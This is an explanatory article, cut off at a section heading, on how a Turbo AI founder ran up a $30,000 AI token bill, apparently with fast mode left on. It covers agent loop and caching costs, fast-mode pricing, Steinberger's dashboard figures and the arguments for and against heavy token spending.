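# The Turbo AI founder's $30,000 AI token bill

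## What happened at Turbo AI

Turbo AI is a study app from Los Angeles that turns lectures and documents into notes, flashcards and quizzes. One of its two founders, 21-year-old Sarthak Dhawan, spent $30,000 on AI tokens in 30 days, according to International Business Times UK's *21-Year-Old Startup Founder Burned $30,000 on AI Tokens in 30 Days* (13 July 2026). He had not intended to spend it. Fast mode, a paid setting that returns a model's output sooner at a higher price per token, was on, and he seems to have noticed only after spending the money. He said "it was worth it."

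AI providers measure and bill the use of a model in tokens, small units of text that average about four characters in English, and they count both input and output. People who chat with a model on a flat monthly subscription rarely have to think about tokens, because the subscription includes a usage allowance. Under metered billing, the customer pays for each token. An account can also combine the two, with metered billing starting once the allowance runs out. Dan Shipper, who runs the media and software company Every, spent around $13,000 in a single month on personal overage charges for OpenAI's Codex, according to Business Today's *This startup CEO spent $13,000 AI bill on OpenAI’s Codex* (2026).

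Codex is a coding agent, an AI system that works on a software task over many steps. It reads files, writes code, runs commands and tests, reads the error messages and tries again. It calls the model repeatedly, and every round uses tokens, so the bill can reach $30,000, which wouldn't happen from typing questions into a chat window. NoCode.tech's *Uber burned its entire 2026 AI coding budget in 4 months* gives a rough estimate that one request for a new feature might use 200,000 tokens, about as much text as a long novel, before the user sees any result.

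Peter Steinberger, the developer behind the open-source project OpenClaw, published better usage figures, which cover roughly 100 Codex agents over 30 days. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burns through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens*, the agents used 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests. That is about 79,000 tokens per request.

The person in charge of the agents sees little of this while it happens. In *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*, Pike describes a startup where agents fixed merge conflicts, updated dependencies and did other chores on their own. The team was shipping faster than ever and answering user requests the same day, but emails about overage charges kept coming in from three providers. When Pike finally added up the weekly spending, it came to $10,000, which the colleague who had set up the agents also thought was too much. That case makes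 it easy to believe that Dhawan spent $30,000 without meaning to.

### The evidence for the bill

The public evidence on Dhawan's bill is thin. Sami Khan reports in International Business Times UK that Dhawan unintentionally ran up the $30,000 bill in a single month. The photo caption says he spent "$30,000 worth of AI tokens" before realising that fast mode was on. The headline includes the words "It Was Worth It", which presumably come from a post or an interview, but no first-hand statement by Dhawan about the bill has turned up. It is therefore unclear which model and tool he used, how many tokens he went through, and what he produced with them.

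The founder may not have paid $30,000. "Invoice" suggests a real charge, but "$30,000 worth" could equally describe a figure on a usage dashboard, which shows what the tokens cost at the provider's prices whether or not anyone pays that amount. The difference can be large. Steinberger's dashboard showed $1,305,088.81 for the 30 days, and news outlets called it his bill, but Tom's Hardware noted that OpenAI, his employer, covers the cost.

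Dhawan's $30,000 was more likely than not money he or the company owed, because Khan used the word "invoice", though one word in a news story is weak evidence. Other widely shared "bills" are estimates made by multiplying a token count by a price. In autumn 2026 Peter Piekarczyk saw on a public profile that the engineer Lauren Tan had used about 1.5 trillion tokens in 30 days. He assumed a price of $8 per million tokens and arrived at roughly $11 million for the month. InfoQ's Chinese-language article *月烧 1.5 万亿 token，年烧 1.32 亿美元？* (2026) applied the average price from a real usage screenshot to the same 1.5 trillion tokens and got about $615,000.

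The sum also doesn't show how many tokens were used, because providers charge different rates for new input, output, and text that the model has already processed and can reuse (prompt caching). InfoQ lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at about $4 per million tokens of ordinary input, $20 for output and $0.20 for reading cached text. At those rates, $30,000 would pay for 1.5 billion tokens if all of them were output and 150 billion if all of them were cached text. Real use falls somewhere in between. The usage screenshot behind InfoQ's estimate shows a total of about $30,000 for 73.3 billion tokens. Dhawan's count could be far lower, because fast mode makes each token more expensive. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes the fast-mode rate in Codex as significantly higher than the standard one.

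The headline doesn't make clear what Dhawan thought was worth it. He may have meant that the work the model produced that month was worth more to him than $30,000. He may have meant the speed, in which case he would presumably leave fast mode on and pay the extra again. Or he may have meant the lesson. The article's photo description includes the phrase "bill came with a lesson", and people do say "worth it" about expensive mistakes they don't plan to repeat. If he meant the work, his comment supports heavy token spending, but a founder's own verdict is weak evidence of the work's value unless he also says what he built. The lesson reading is closer to evidence against such spending, since it suggests the money bought little else.

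International Business Times UK filed the story under the keyword "tokenmaxxing", which means using as many AI tokens as possible, either in the belief that more use brings more output or to show commitment to AI. The term fits this case poorly because tokenmaxxing is deliberate and Dhawan, by Khan's account, overspent by accident. He may have chosen to use AI heavily and still been surprised by the total, but the report of an unplanned bill is not evidence that he was trying to use as many tokens as possible.

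### The company

Khan calls Turbo AI "an early-stage artificial intelligence startup", a description that fit in 2024, when its founders were students. Dhawan was at Duke University and his childhood friend Rudy Arora was at Northwestern, and their product was called TurboLearn AI. For the first two weeks after the launch, they could only afford to market it by making TikTok videos together, according to The Daily Northwestern's *This NU student and his friend founded the next AI study tool* (2024). They made more than 40. One drew millions of views, more viral videos followed, and the new sign-ups brought in enough money to hire influencers. Arora said he would have moved on to a different idea after another three weeks without a hit. The company also won the $100,000 grand prize at Northwestern's student startup competition that year.

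Dhawan had already founded Umax, an AI self-improvement app, at 18. He grew it to over 20 million users and $6 million in yearly revenue, according to Product Hunt's *Sarthak Dhawan* page. He later dropped out of Duke, where he was studying mathematics and computer science.

Turbo AI has grown quickly since then. In October 2024, Dhawan put the number of users at approximately 500,000 in The Duke Chronicle's *'Learn faster'* (2024). A year later, Mugglehead's *College dropouts develop AI notepad tool being used by millions* repeated the main figures from the founders' interview with the technology site TechCrunch: 5 million users, up from 1 million at the start of the year, over $10 million in annual revenue, a team of 15, and about 20,000 new users a day. An automated summary of a video interview with Jack Neel, *"AI Killed College!" How This Dropout Makes $1M/Month With His AI Study App*,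 from about early 2026, gives around 8 million users and more than $1 million in monthly revenue. The user numbers are consistent, since 20,000 new users a day would add 3 million in five months.

That summary misspells both founders' names and calls them brothers. It mentions a recent valuation of over $200 million next to a remark about crypto custody, which has no obvious connection to a study app, so the valuation is best left aside. The 8 million figure is safer because it also appears there in a direct quotation from the founders.

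Turbo AI has raised little outside money. Sacra's *Turbo AI*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, lists $750,000 in total funding, from a single seed round in July 2024. The founders and a few angel investors (individuals who put their own money into young companies) supplied it, and no venture capital firm took part. The founders seem to have limited outside investment on principle. In the Neel interview, one of them argues that a company has to earn enough to sustain itself, because investors get equity and the founders "don't actually make the decisions anymore."

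The label "early-stage" is defensible if it refers to funding, since a seed round is about as early as funding gets. But it is misleading as a description of the business in July 2026. If the founders' figures are right, Turbo AI had millions of users and revenue of about $1 million a month. The revenue figure doesn't show how much was left after costs.

Brut's *Who Are Rudy Arora And Sarthak Dhawan?* reports that the company "crossed $13 million in revenue" before the founders turned 21, but doesn't specify whether this is a yearly figure or the total to date. Subscription businesses often quote annual recurring revenue, which is current subscription income expressed as a yearly rate. If the $13 million is annual recurring revenue, it equals just under $1.1 million a month, which is consistent with the "over $1 million" in the Neel interview.

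The annual reading looks more likely, though Brut's wording does not rule out the cumulative one. Both founders were 20 in October 2025 and Dhawan was 21 by the following July, so the company had at most some months after October to reach the cumulative mark. At $10 million to $12 million a year, it would have taken in $5 million or $6 million in half a year. It would have needed to earn about $7 million more before October, when most of its users had joined only a few months earlier.

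### Building the product or running it

A company like Turbo AI buys tokens for two purposes. Development spending is for AI that helps its staff build the product. Pike's $10,000 a week was development spending. Serving cost is for AI that runs inside the product each time a customer uses it, such as when a model turns a student's lecture recording into notes and flashcards.

Serving cost rises with the number of customers and how much they use the app, and a subscription business covers it from what those customers pay. The founders evidently think about it a good deal, since the summary of the Neel interview mentions both the cost of inference (running a trained model) and unit economics (whether each customer brings in more than they cost). Development spending isn't tied to customers or usage. One engineer running many agents can double it in a week while the number of customers stays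 the same, and whether the money was well spent depends on what the agents built.

Dhawan's bill was probably development spending. Khan presents it as a bill Dhawan ran up in one month with a setting he had not noticed, which is how people run up bills with coding agents. Fast mode is a setting in Codex, and Steinberger's agents used it there too. Brut also credits AI with helping the founders develop and improve the platform faster. The cost of serving users would be an odd subject for such a story, because an app with millions of users pays for its models every month, and a company that watches its unit economics would expect that bill.

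The $30,000 may not have been development spending. The photo caption mentions an "LLM setting" (LLM is short for large language model) but not coding. A developer could have chosen a faster, more expensive service for the model inside the app and forgotten about it until the bill came at the end of the month. In that case the $30,000 would be a serving cost, and the fix would be to change one line of the product's code. The tokens may also have gone to neither development nor serving. Shipper runs a company and uses Codex to write emails, so a large bill from a coding agent does not prove that anybody was coding. Still, development spending best fits the few known facts. If that is what it was, the size of the bill needs explaining, because the company has only about 15 people who could start agents, and Khan attributes the whole sum to one of them.

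## How a month of AI use comes to $30,000

One person can run up $30,000 in a month because a coding agent sends the model the same text again and again, and the provider charges for it every time. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's agent. Codex assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the tools it can use and the user's request. The model returns either a finished reply or a request to run a tool, such as one that opens a file. Codex runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. Each request to the model has to include all the earlier context, so the fiftieth contains everything from the previous forty-nine. A single instruction from the user can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

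### The price of one session

In mid-2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed the model Claude Opus 4.8 at $5 per million tokens of new input and $25 per million tokens of output. With prompt caching, storing text for five minutes costs $6.25 per million tokens, and reading it back costs $0.50, a tenth of the normal input price.

Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and code, and then calls the model 100 times. On each call the model writes 500 tokens and the resulting command returns another 1,500, so the prompt grows by 2,000 tokens per call. The last prompt is 218,000 tokens long, but the 100 prompts total 11.9 million. These numbers are invented, but the average prompt of 119,000 tokens is only about 50% above the 79,000 tokens per request that Steinberger's agents used.

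| Part of the session | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text, stored in the cache | 218,000 | $6.25 | $1.36 |
| Cached text, read again | 11,682,000 | $0.50 | $5.84 |
| Output | 50,000 | $25.00 | $1.25 |
| Total | 11,950,000 | | $8.45 |

Without caching, the customer would pay $5 per million tokens for all the input, and the session would cost $60.75. Even with caching, rereading old text makes up 69% of the cost and the model's own writing only 15%. Input tokens also account for most of the cost of real agentic coding runs, even with caching, according to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), a study of agents' token use. Using OpenAI would have made little difference. Its *GPT-5.5* lists that model at $5 for input, $0.50 for cached input and $30 for output, which brings the same session to $8.43.

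The cost of a session grows faster than its length. Bolin points out that, with caching, the computing work grows in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of its square. Caching lowers the bill less, because the provider still charges a tenth of the input price for every cached token on every call. If the agent in the example makes 200 calls instead of 100, the cost rises from $8.45 to $26.80. On GPT-5.5 the longer session would cost even more, because OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by half once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens.

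Codex limits this growth by compacting the conversation, or replacing the history with a shorter version once it passes a set length. But methods that cut the number of tokens can raise the cost, according to *Context Has a Price* (2026). The provider can reuse a stored prompt only up to the first point where the new one differs, so a change near the beginning makes the customer pay the uncached price for everything after it. Switching models or changing the list of tools partway through also loses the cache, and a long pause can too. If the agent in the example waits ten minutes for a slow test suite near the end of its session, the five-minute cache expires, and storing the conversation again on the next call costs $1.36, instead of $0.11 to read it from the cache.

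All this makes a bill hard to predict. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* describes token use as heavy-tailed, meaning a few tasks use far more tokens than the rest. When the researchers asked agents to estimate their own token use before starting a task, the estimates correlated only weakly to moderately with actual use.

Anthropic's worked example gives a much lower figure, about $0.53 with caching for an hour of coding on Opus 4.8 that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. At that rate, $30,000 would pay for about 57,000 hours. The example must describe very light use, because an agent with a long prompt sends more than 50,000 tokens in a single call.

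At $8.45 a session, $30,000 buys about 3,550 sessions, or 118 a day for 30 days. That is possible with a large group of agents running unattended, but it's a lot for one founder. In fast mode, it takes far fewer sessions to reach $30,000.

### What fast mode costs

Fast mode runs the same model with quicker output. Users turn it on by typing "/fast" in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, the Claude Code manual page as it stood in June 2026, output is up to 2.5 times faster with no change in quality. By default, the setting stays on in later sessions until the user turns it off. A small icon next to the prompt shows that it is on, but users can easily stop noticing it. The monthly total may not alert them either, because in the November version of *Fast mode*, individual subscribers see one figure for extra usage, with no separate line for fast mode.

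Codex has a similar command, and OpenAI's *Speed* gives the speed gain as 1.5 times. Users can also make fast mode the default in a configuration file. Developers who call OpenAI's models directly can choose it for a single request or a whole project, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers*. OpenAI called that service "priority processing" until 30 July 2026, more than two weeks after the story about Dhawan came out. If the setting Dhawan found was labelled "Fast Mode", it was therefore more likely in a coding agent or Anthropic's developer service than in OpenAI's developer service. Other tools may use the same name, so this narrows the options only a little.

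The price of fast mode depends heavily on the model. In June 2026, Anthropic charged $10 for input and $50 for output on Opus 4.8, twice the standard rate. On the older Opus 4.7, where fast mode remained available until 24 July, it charged $30 and $150, six times the standard rate. The launch price in February was also six times the standard rate, as the blogger Willison (2026) noted in *Claude*, although an introductory discount halved it for the first days. OpenAI's Codex users paid 2.5 times the standard rate on GPT-5.5 and twice the standard rate on GPT-5.4. By November, both companies charged twice the standard rate on most of their current models, but OpenAI had added an "Ultrafast" setting regularly priced at six times the standard rate.

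Anthropic also sells a batch service that returns results later at half the standard price. A million output tokens from Opus 4.8 could therefore cost $12.50 in batch, $25 at the standard rate or $50 in fast mode.

The higher price applies to the whole bill, including the cached text that makes up most of it, but only part of the work gets faster. Anthropic's *Fast mode* page for developers says that the model writes faster once it has started, but that the wait for its first word stays about the same. Fast mode also doesn't shorten a ten-minute test run.

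The software company WorkOS tested how much time fast mode saves and what it costs. It ran the same coding task four times in each setting and calculated costs from token counts and published rates. In Codex, fast mode cut the median time from 2,230 seconds to 1,569 and raised the cost from $13.26 to $29.84. That is an extra $16.58 to save 11 minutes, or about $90 per hour saved. WorkOS also ran the task at standard speed through OpenAI's API, the metered service for developers, which took 1,544 seconds and cost $10.73. Fast mode in Codex was therefore no faster than a service that cost about a third as much. Four runs of one task are a small sample, but the result is a good reason to measure the speed-up before paying for it.

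Ninety dollars an hour can be a fair price when a developer is waiting for the agent, but nobody benefits from the saved time when the agent works overnight. Anthropic recommends standard speed for long autonomous tasks, which use the most tokens.

### How much of the $30,000 could be premium

A short formula separates the work from the price of speed. Let S be what all the month's work would have cost at standard speed, f the share of S that ran in fast mode, and m the price multiple. The standard-speed part costs S(1 − f) and the fast part costs Sfm. Added together, they give the bill, B:

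B = S(1 + f(m − 1))

The fast-mode premium is Sf(m − 1), the part of the bill that the customer would have avoided by running the same work at standard speed. For a bill of $30,000, the formula gives these values of S:

| Price multiple (m) | Where it applied in mid-2026 | S if all the work ran fast | S if half of it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.8; GPT-5.4 in Codex | $15,000 | $20,000 |
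| 2.5 | GPT-5.5 in Codex | $12,000 | about $17,100 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $5,000 | about $8,600 |

If all the work ran fast, it cost twice the standard price on Opus 4.8 or six times the standard price on Opus 4.7. The $30,000 bill would then cover $15,000 worth of work at standard prices plus a $15,000 premium on Opus 4.8, or $5,000 worth of work plus a $25,000 premium on Opus 4.7. That pays for about 59 of the sample sessions a day on Opus 4.8 or about 20 a day on Opus 4.7. One person running a few agents side by side could plausibly get through 20.

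The formula leaves out the cost of switching to fast mode in the middle of a conversation. The first time a Claude Code user does this in a conversation, Anthropic charges the full fast price for the entire conversation so far, as if all of it were new. For the 218,000-token conversation in the example, that comes to $2.18 on Opus 4.8 and $6.54 on Opus 4.7. Doing this in many long conversations would noticeably increase the bill.

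Fast mode can also raise S itself, because an agent with an endless list of tasks completes more of them per day when it runs faster. At 1.5 times the speed and 2.5 times the price, it would cost 3.75 times as much per day. Part of that increase pays for additional work, so it doesn't count as premium, but the monthly total still rises by more than the price multiple alone.

### Steinberger's bills

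Steinberger's figures from May 2026, 603 billion tokens for $1,305,088.81, show the same arithmetic on a much larger scale. He had joined OpenAI in February and ran the Codex agents with a team of three. The agents reviewed proposed code changes, looked for security holes, removed duplicate bug reports and wrote fixes for OpenClaw. When someone asked whether this was really his usage, he replied, "Yup. At least on this account," according to PC Gamer's *The creator of OpenClaw used $1,300,000+ of OpenAI tokens in 30 days*.

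Each of the roughly 100 agents made about 2,500 requests a day, or one every 34 seconds around the clock, and cost about $13,000 for the month. At that rate, two or three agents running nonstop would reach $30,000 in a month.

Dividing Steinberger's total by his number of tokens gives an average of about $2.16 per million. At that rate, $30,000 buys about 14 billion tokens. This is only an illustration, because Dhawan may have used a different model and a different mix of new input, cached input and output. OpenAI's fast-mode prices for GPT-5.5, the top model on the dashboard, are $12.50 per million tokens for new input, $1.25 for cached input and $75 for output. If all of Steinberger's work ran on that model at those prices, at least 92% of his tokens must have been cached input, or the average would have been higher.

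Steinberger said the total reflected fast-mode prices and that the same usage would have cost around $300,000 without fast mode, Tom's Hardware reported. Applying that ratio to Dhawan's $30,000 gives about $6,900 at standard speed. This figure is also only an illustration, and is less reliable than the token count.

The $300,000 is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's published prices. OpenAI's multiple of 2.5 would reduce the $1.3 million to about $522,000, and the 70% saving quoted by PC Gamer would leave about $390,000. At standard speed, 603 billion tokens of GPT-5.5 would cost $301,500 even if all of them were cached input, the cheapest kind. Some of the tokens may have come from cheaper models, or Steinberger's figure may be a rough estimate. Dividing Dhawan's bill by 2.5 instead of by Steinberger's ratio would reduce it to $12,000 rather than $6,900.

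At a conference held by the internet company Cloudflare in October 2026, Steinberger put the previous month's token costs at about $10 million, according to 金融界's *OpenClaw小龙虾之父谈AI智能体* (2026). That is more than seven times the May figure. When the audience gasped, he added that not all of the usage had been useful. InfoQ describes the number as a spoken estimate, and Steinberger gave no token count, so nobody can check it as they can the May figure. Investors cover the cost, and Cloudflare's technology chief, Dane Knecht, recalled at the conference that Steinberger had once admitted to having an almost unlimited token budget.

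### Subscriptions and dashboard figures

A flat subscription can supply the same tokens for far less than metered billing. Tom's Hardware estimates that a $200-a-month Codex Pro subscription provides $5,000 to $6,000 of use at API prices. At that rate, the $300,000 that Steinberger estimated for standard speed equals 50 to 60 subscriptions, costing $10,000 to $12,000 a month in total.

OpenAI, Anthropic and the coding tool Cursor accept this gap because they are subsidising subscriptions to compete for developers. The subsidy is probably smaller than the gap suggests, since API prices presumably include a profit margin. Most subscribers also use far less than $5,000 worth of tokens. OpenAI puts the average cost of Codex at $100 to $200 per developer per month, so light users help to pay for heavy ones.

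Usage limits stop the heaviest users from making the arrangement too expensive for the provider. OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* describes the $20 Plus plan as enough for "a few focused coding sessions each week" and lists Pro limits that are five or twenty times as high. A heavy user might pay $200 for the first few thousand dollars' worth of tokens, then buy credits to go past the limit and pay close to full price for the next few thousand.

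Moving to a different plan can also raise a bill without a sudden jump in the amount of work. Marty Kausas, who runs the startup Pylon, wrote that its Anthropic bill was going from $400,000 to $1.4 million a year because the company had passed 150 seats and had to take the enterprise plan, according to Business Insider's *AI founder declares the 'era of token-maxxing is coming to an end'*.

Fast mode can eliminate the subscriber's discount, because Anthropic bills it separately from the first token, even when the subscriber has plenty of monthly allowance left. Someone who leaves it on in Claude Code can therefore run up a large bill while barely using the subscription they already paid for.

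The gap between subscription and metered prices also means that a dashboard figure may not be money that anyone paid. According to InfoQ, Steinberger's $1.3 million came from a screenshot of CodexBar, a usage-tracking app that had priced the tokens at fast-mode rates. Such a calculation doesn't show whether a flat fee had already covered the tokens or whether the customer had negotiated a volume discount, which Anthropic offers case by case. OpenAI's rules also make the $1.3 million look more like an estimate than an invoice. In May, Codex users could get fast mode only by signing in with a ChatGPT account, while those who connected through the API paid standard API prices, yet news outlets described Steinberger's total as API spending at fast-mode rates.

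Whether all of Dhawan's $30,000 was actually charged depends on the tool. If it was Claude Code, the fast-mode part was almost certainly a real charge, because no subscription covers fast mode. If it was Codex on a subscription, some of the $30,000 could be the list price of tokens that the monthly fee already covered.

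## The case for heavy token spending

Even if Dhawan paid the full $30,000, some prominent investors and founders would see nothing wrong with a bill of that size. They argue that a young company is short of engineers and time, and that spending on tokens can now make up for both. Diana Hu, a partner at Y Combinator, which funds and advises early-stage startups, gives the fullest version of the argument in the firm's *The Playbook For Building An AI Native Company* (2026). She tells founders to maximise token use instead of headcount and accept an "uncomfortably high API bill", because the staff it replaces would cost far more.

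The argument has four premises. Tokens replace or multiply engineers' labour. Speed is worth more to a small team than the tokens cost. A company can reuse the instructions it writes for its agents. Founders learn what the tools can do only by using them heavily.

### Tokens and engineers

Hu describes a "software factory", in which a person writes a specification and tests that define success. Agents then write the code, run the tests and revise until the code passes. The person still decides what to build and judges the result, but one engineer can run many loops at once. More loops use more tokens but don't add salaries. Hu said in Stanford Online's *The AI Native Company* (2026), a lecture with Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, that the firm's own engineers had halved their sprints (the short periods that software teams plan around) and produced ten times as much work.

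Tan's main evidence is his own coding. The first version of Posterous, a blogging service he co-founded in 2008, cost about $4 million and took six to ten people up to two years, depending on the account. He later rebuilt it with one co-founder for about $100,000 in around three months. In January 2026 he built it a third time in about five days, using Claude Code on a $200-a-month subscription. He tells the story and advises that "you should token max" in *Tokenmaxxing* (2026), an episode of Y Combinator's podcast.

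The third version is impressive, and it also researches articles, which the original didn't do. But Tan already knew what to build, and the cost had fallen forty-fold on the second attempt, before coding agents existed. The $200 is also weak support for large bills, because it suggests that a skilled person can get a great deal out of a subscription. Dhawan's bill was 150 times as high, so the case for heavy spending depends on the other $29,800 buying a lot too.

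Tan also says he does about 400 times as much work as in 2013, measured in lines of code with padding removed. He was coding part-time in 2013 and wrote about 14 lines a day, so the baseline is very low. He concedes that people can game line counts and says the real test is whether the software works and customers pay for it.

Swan AI, a four-person company that sells AI agents to sales and marketing teams, has a bill closer to Dhawan's. In April 2026 its chief executive, Amos Bar-Joseph, posted what he said was an Anthropic receipt for $113,421.87 and wrote that he had "never been more proud of an invoice", according to Business Insider's *Startup CEO says he's proud his 4-person team racked up a $113,000*. That is about $28,400 per person for the month. In 404 Media's *Startups Brag They Spend More Money on AI Than Human Employees*, he describes part of the bill as Swan's sales, engineering,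 support and legal staff. He judges the spending by whether it lets Swan grow without hiring.

That test is easy to pass, because a company can avoid hiring and still lose money. Bar-Joseph said annual recurring revenue was in the "seven-figure" range and had risen by roughly $200,000 in a week, but Swan declined to give exact figures. Twelve such invoices would come to nearly $1.4 million. Some of the bill may also be the cost of serving customers, since Swan sells agents, and a company can't avoid that cost by hiring engineers.

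Chen Avnery, a co-founder of Fundable AI, commented under the post that the $113,000 was "your headcount budget allocated differently". Fundable AI uses AI to process loan documents, work that would normally take a team of 15. Avnery's description fits if the company would otherwise have hired those people, but the spending is a new cost if it had neither the money nor the plan to hire them. Avnery adds that the maths works when AI produces ten times the output of the same money spent on people. That threshold is stricter than necessary, since any increase in output for the same money would be a gain. Avnery also claims that "token spend grows linearly while output grows exponentially", but offers no figures.

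Andrew Pignanelli, who founded the General Intelligence Company, said he spends more on AI than on salaries "depending on the day", and gave $4,000 of Claude Opus tokens as that day's figure. His claim is more modest than the headline suggests, and than 404 Media's report that he usually spends more on AI. The chief executive of Mercor, a $10 billion company that supplies human experts to train AI models, said without such a qualification that tokens for internal agents cost more than employees, according to *Mercor CEO Says It Now Spends More on AI Tokens* (2026).

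Other advocates keep their staff and give them more tokens. Dan Shipper doubled the headcount at Every while automating as much as possible, according to Platformer's *The website that created an AI clone of its editor in chief*. Every pays when employees exceed their AI allowances and treats token budgets as a normal staff cost, like laptops or health insurance, Business Today reported. Shipper still got "some side eye" from the chief operating officer for a $13,000 monthly AI bill, the highest he remembers paying.

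Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, gave the best-known version of this argument in March 2026. On the All-In podcast, he said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 a year didn't use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he'd be "deeply alarmed"* notes that he offered this as a thought experiment and compared such an engineer to a chip designer who insists on paper and pencil. Fortune (2026) reported that he also imagined giving engineers tokens worth about half their base pay, on top of that pay, so that they could be "amplified 10 times".

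Huang's argument works even if the productivity gain is much smaller than tenfold. If tokens raise the yearly cost of an engineer from $500,000 to $750,000, the company breaks even once the engineer produces 50% more work of the same value. The weakness is that Huang sets a minimum for spending, not for results. An engineer who uses $125,000 of tokens at standard speed could reach $250,000 by turning on fast mode at twice the price, without doing any more work. Dhawan's spending for the month exceeded Huang's minimum of about $20,800, and fast mode may be the reason.

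### What speed is worth to a small company

Hu argues that startups have the most to gain from agents. A new company can design its work around them from the first day, while an established one has to change years of habits while keeping its product running. The reasoning is plausible, though Hu's claim that startups can move a thousand times faster than incumbents is hard to take literally.

Fast growth also makes time more valuable. Tan told the Stanford students that the average company in Y Combinator's recent batches grew 10% a week, a rate that once only the top 1% reached. If a startup with revenue of $100,000 a month grows that fast, and $30,000 of tokens lets it reach each later revenue level a week sooner, its revenue will be 10% higher at any given time. The extra revenue will add up to more than $30,000 within two or three months. For a company of the same size that grows 10%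 a year, gaining a week is worth only about $180 a month.

The tokens may not save that week, because agents speed up the writing of code, and code isn't always what holds a company back. When Turbo AI launched, its founders had a product but needed a viral TikTok video. The growth of Y Combinator's companies doesn't prove that the tokens save time either, because many of these companies sell AI products at a time of high demand.

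### Reusable instructions

One argument for heavy token spending is that part of the bill is an investment, because the company pays once to work out a procedure and then uses it many times. Tan's agents follow "skills", plain-text instructions that he compares to the checklist an event organiser writes for the next event. He works through a task with an agent until he likes the result, then tells it to "skillify" the procedure, which means turning it into a skill with any code it needs. Y Combinator made one skill by condensing months of transcripts of its partners' advice sessions with founders.

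Tan says that writing the skill and the code are only two of ten steps, and most of the others are tests, including whether the agent picks the right skill at the right moment. Long instructions add to every later bill. Tan mentions instruction files of around 40,000 tokens, which would add about $2.20 to the 100-call session that costs $8.45 on Claude Opus 4.8. His remedy is an index, which he calls a resolver, so that the agent loads an instruction only when a task requires it.

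Reuse can justify a high bill at the start, but it should also make each task cheaper later. Swan's invoices due in February and March were for about $51,000 and $28,000, well below the $113,000 that followed. Swan may have given its agents far more work, but Bar-Joseph's figures don't include a cost per task. Tan also gives his skills away, so another startup can download them instead of paying to develop its own.

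### Learning by heavy use

Hu says founders "cannot outsource" their conviction about AI and have to work with coding agents until their assumptions about what is possible break down. In Axios' *Tokenmaxxer* (2026), the developer Sigrid Jin, who used 50 billion tokens in a year, says most people underestimate AI because they use free or $20 plans. Jin tells friends to spend as much on AI as on rent. A speaker in *Tokenmaxxing*, probably a co-host rather than Tan, also compares tokens to rent. The speaker thinks new founders who balk at San Francisco prices should pay them because living there brings opportunities they would otherwise miss, and that they should pay for tokens for the same reason.

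This premise is the easiest to accept, since people who have used coding agents for a month know more about them than people who haven't. But it supports a smaller bill than Dhawan's. The rents in question are thousands of dollars a month. The podcast also defends spending $500 on tokens in a single day, which over 30 days would come to $15,000, half of what Dhawan spent.

Founders who wait can get the same knowledge for less money. Bill Nguyen, a serial entrepreneur who pays by the token for an assistant that runs many models at once, told Semafor that he had "just paid to get a little peek into the future". He expects his usage to be ordinary in a year or two, when tokens cost less. Founders can also learn from each other. Tan used only Claude Code until founders at a Y Combinator event explained why they preferred Codex for the hardest problems.

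### Where Dhawan fits

Dhawan is only partly one of these advocates. In the comment that International Business Times UK quotes, he defended the bill after it arrived, whereas Hu, Bar-Joseph and Huang recommend choosing to spend heavily. Their argument could justify what his work would have cost at standard speed, but it doesn't automatically justify the fast-mode premium, because he didn't know he was paying it and so couldn't weigh whether faster output was worth the extra money.

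The closest parallel is Pylon's Marty Kausas, who wrote that "we should spend tokens to grow as aggressively as possible" and admitted in the same piece that he had accidentally spent $4,000 in a day, according to Business Insider. He thinks the return is clear for engineers but less clear for other roles, and he predicts that spend limits are coming. An accidental bill suggests that nobody compared the cost with the likely benefit, even if the spender believes in heavy spending.

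### The advocates' interests

Many of these advocates profit when other people buy tokens. Nvidia sells the chips that run the models. Y Combinator owns about 0.6% of OpenAI, a stake worth over $5 billion, according to an unnamed source quoted by Gruber (2026). Mercor counts OpenAI and Anthropic among its customers, and Every gets early access to both companies' models. *What is tokenmaxxing?* (Bergmann, 2026) quotes a partner at Sequoia, a venture capital firm that has invested in Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, as saying that "we all should be tokenmaxxing". Swan has no paid marketing budget, so a viral post about its invoice is useful free advertising. Steinberger's $10 million month is weak evidence of value for money, because OpenAI both sells the tokens and pays for them.

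The advocates' financial interest doesn't make their argument wrong, though. Whether Huang's engineer produces 50% more doesn't depend on who sells the chips. The advocates may also have held their belief before they had a financial interest, since people who think AI multiplies labour have a good reason to start AI companies or invest in them. Bergmann accepts that the advocates may be sincere. Critics can have interests too, and Bergmann writes for IBM, which sells AI consulting.

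Selection bias is a bigger problem than insincerity in founders' public accounts of heavy token spending. A founder whose agents did $113,000 worth of useful work has good reason to post the invoice, while one whose agents wasted the money will probably keep quiet. Even if every account is honest, together they make heavy spending look better than it usually is.

A company can check the claim about reuse in its own records by comparing what the same task cost before and after it wrote the instructions. A founder can test the claim about learning for a few hundred dollars. The claims about labour and speed need evidence from people who don't profit from the answer, and that evidence has to cover the effect of additional spending, not just AI use in general. Tan's rebuilt blog shows what $200 can buy, but it doesn't show what a founder gets for the last $10,000 of a $30,000 bill.

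## The case for judging output and limiting spending

Critics of heavy token spending make two claims that stories about the end of tokenmaxxing often treat as one. The first is that the number of tokens people use is a poor measure of their work. The second is that companies should keep using AI but limit what they spend on it. A company can accept the first claim without limiting spending, or it can cap everyone's spending and still rank its staff by tokens.

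### Tokens as a measure of work

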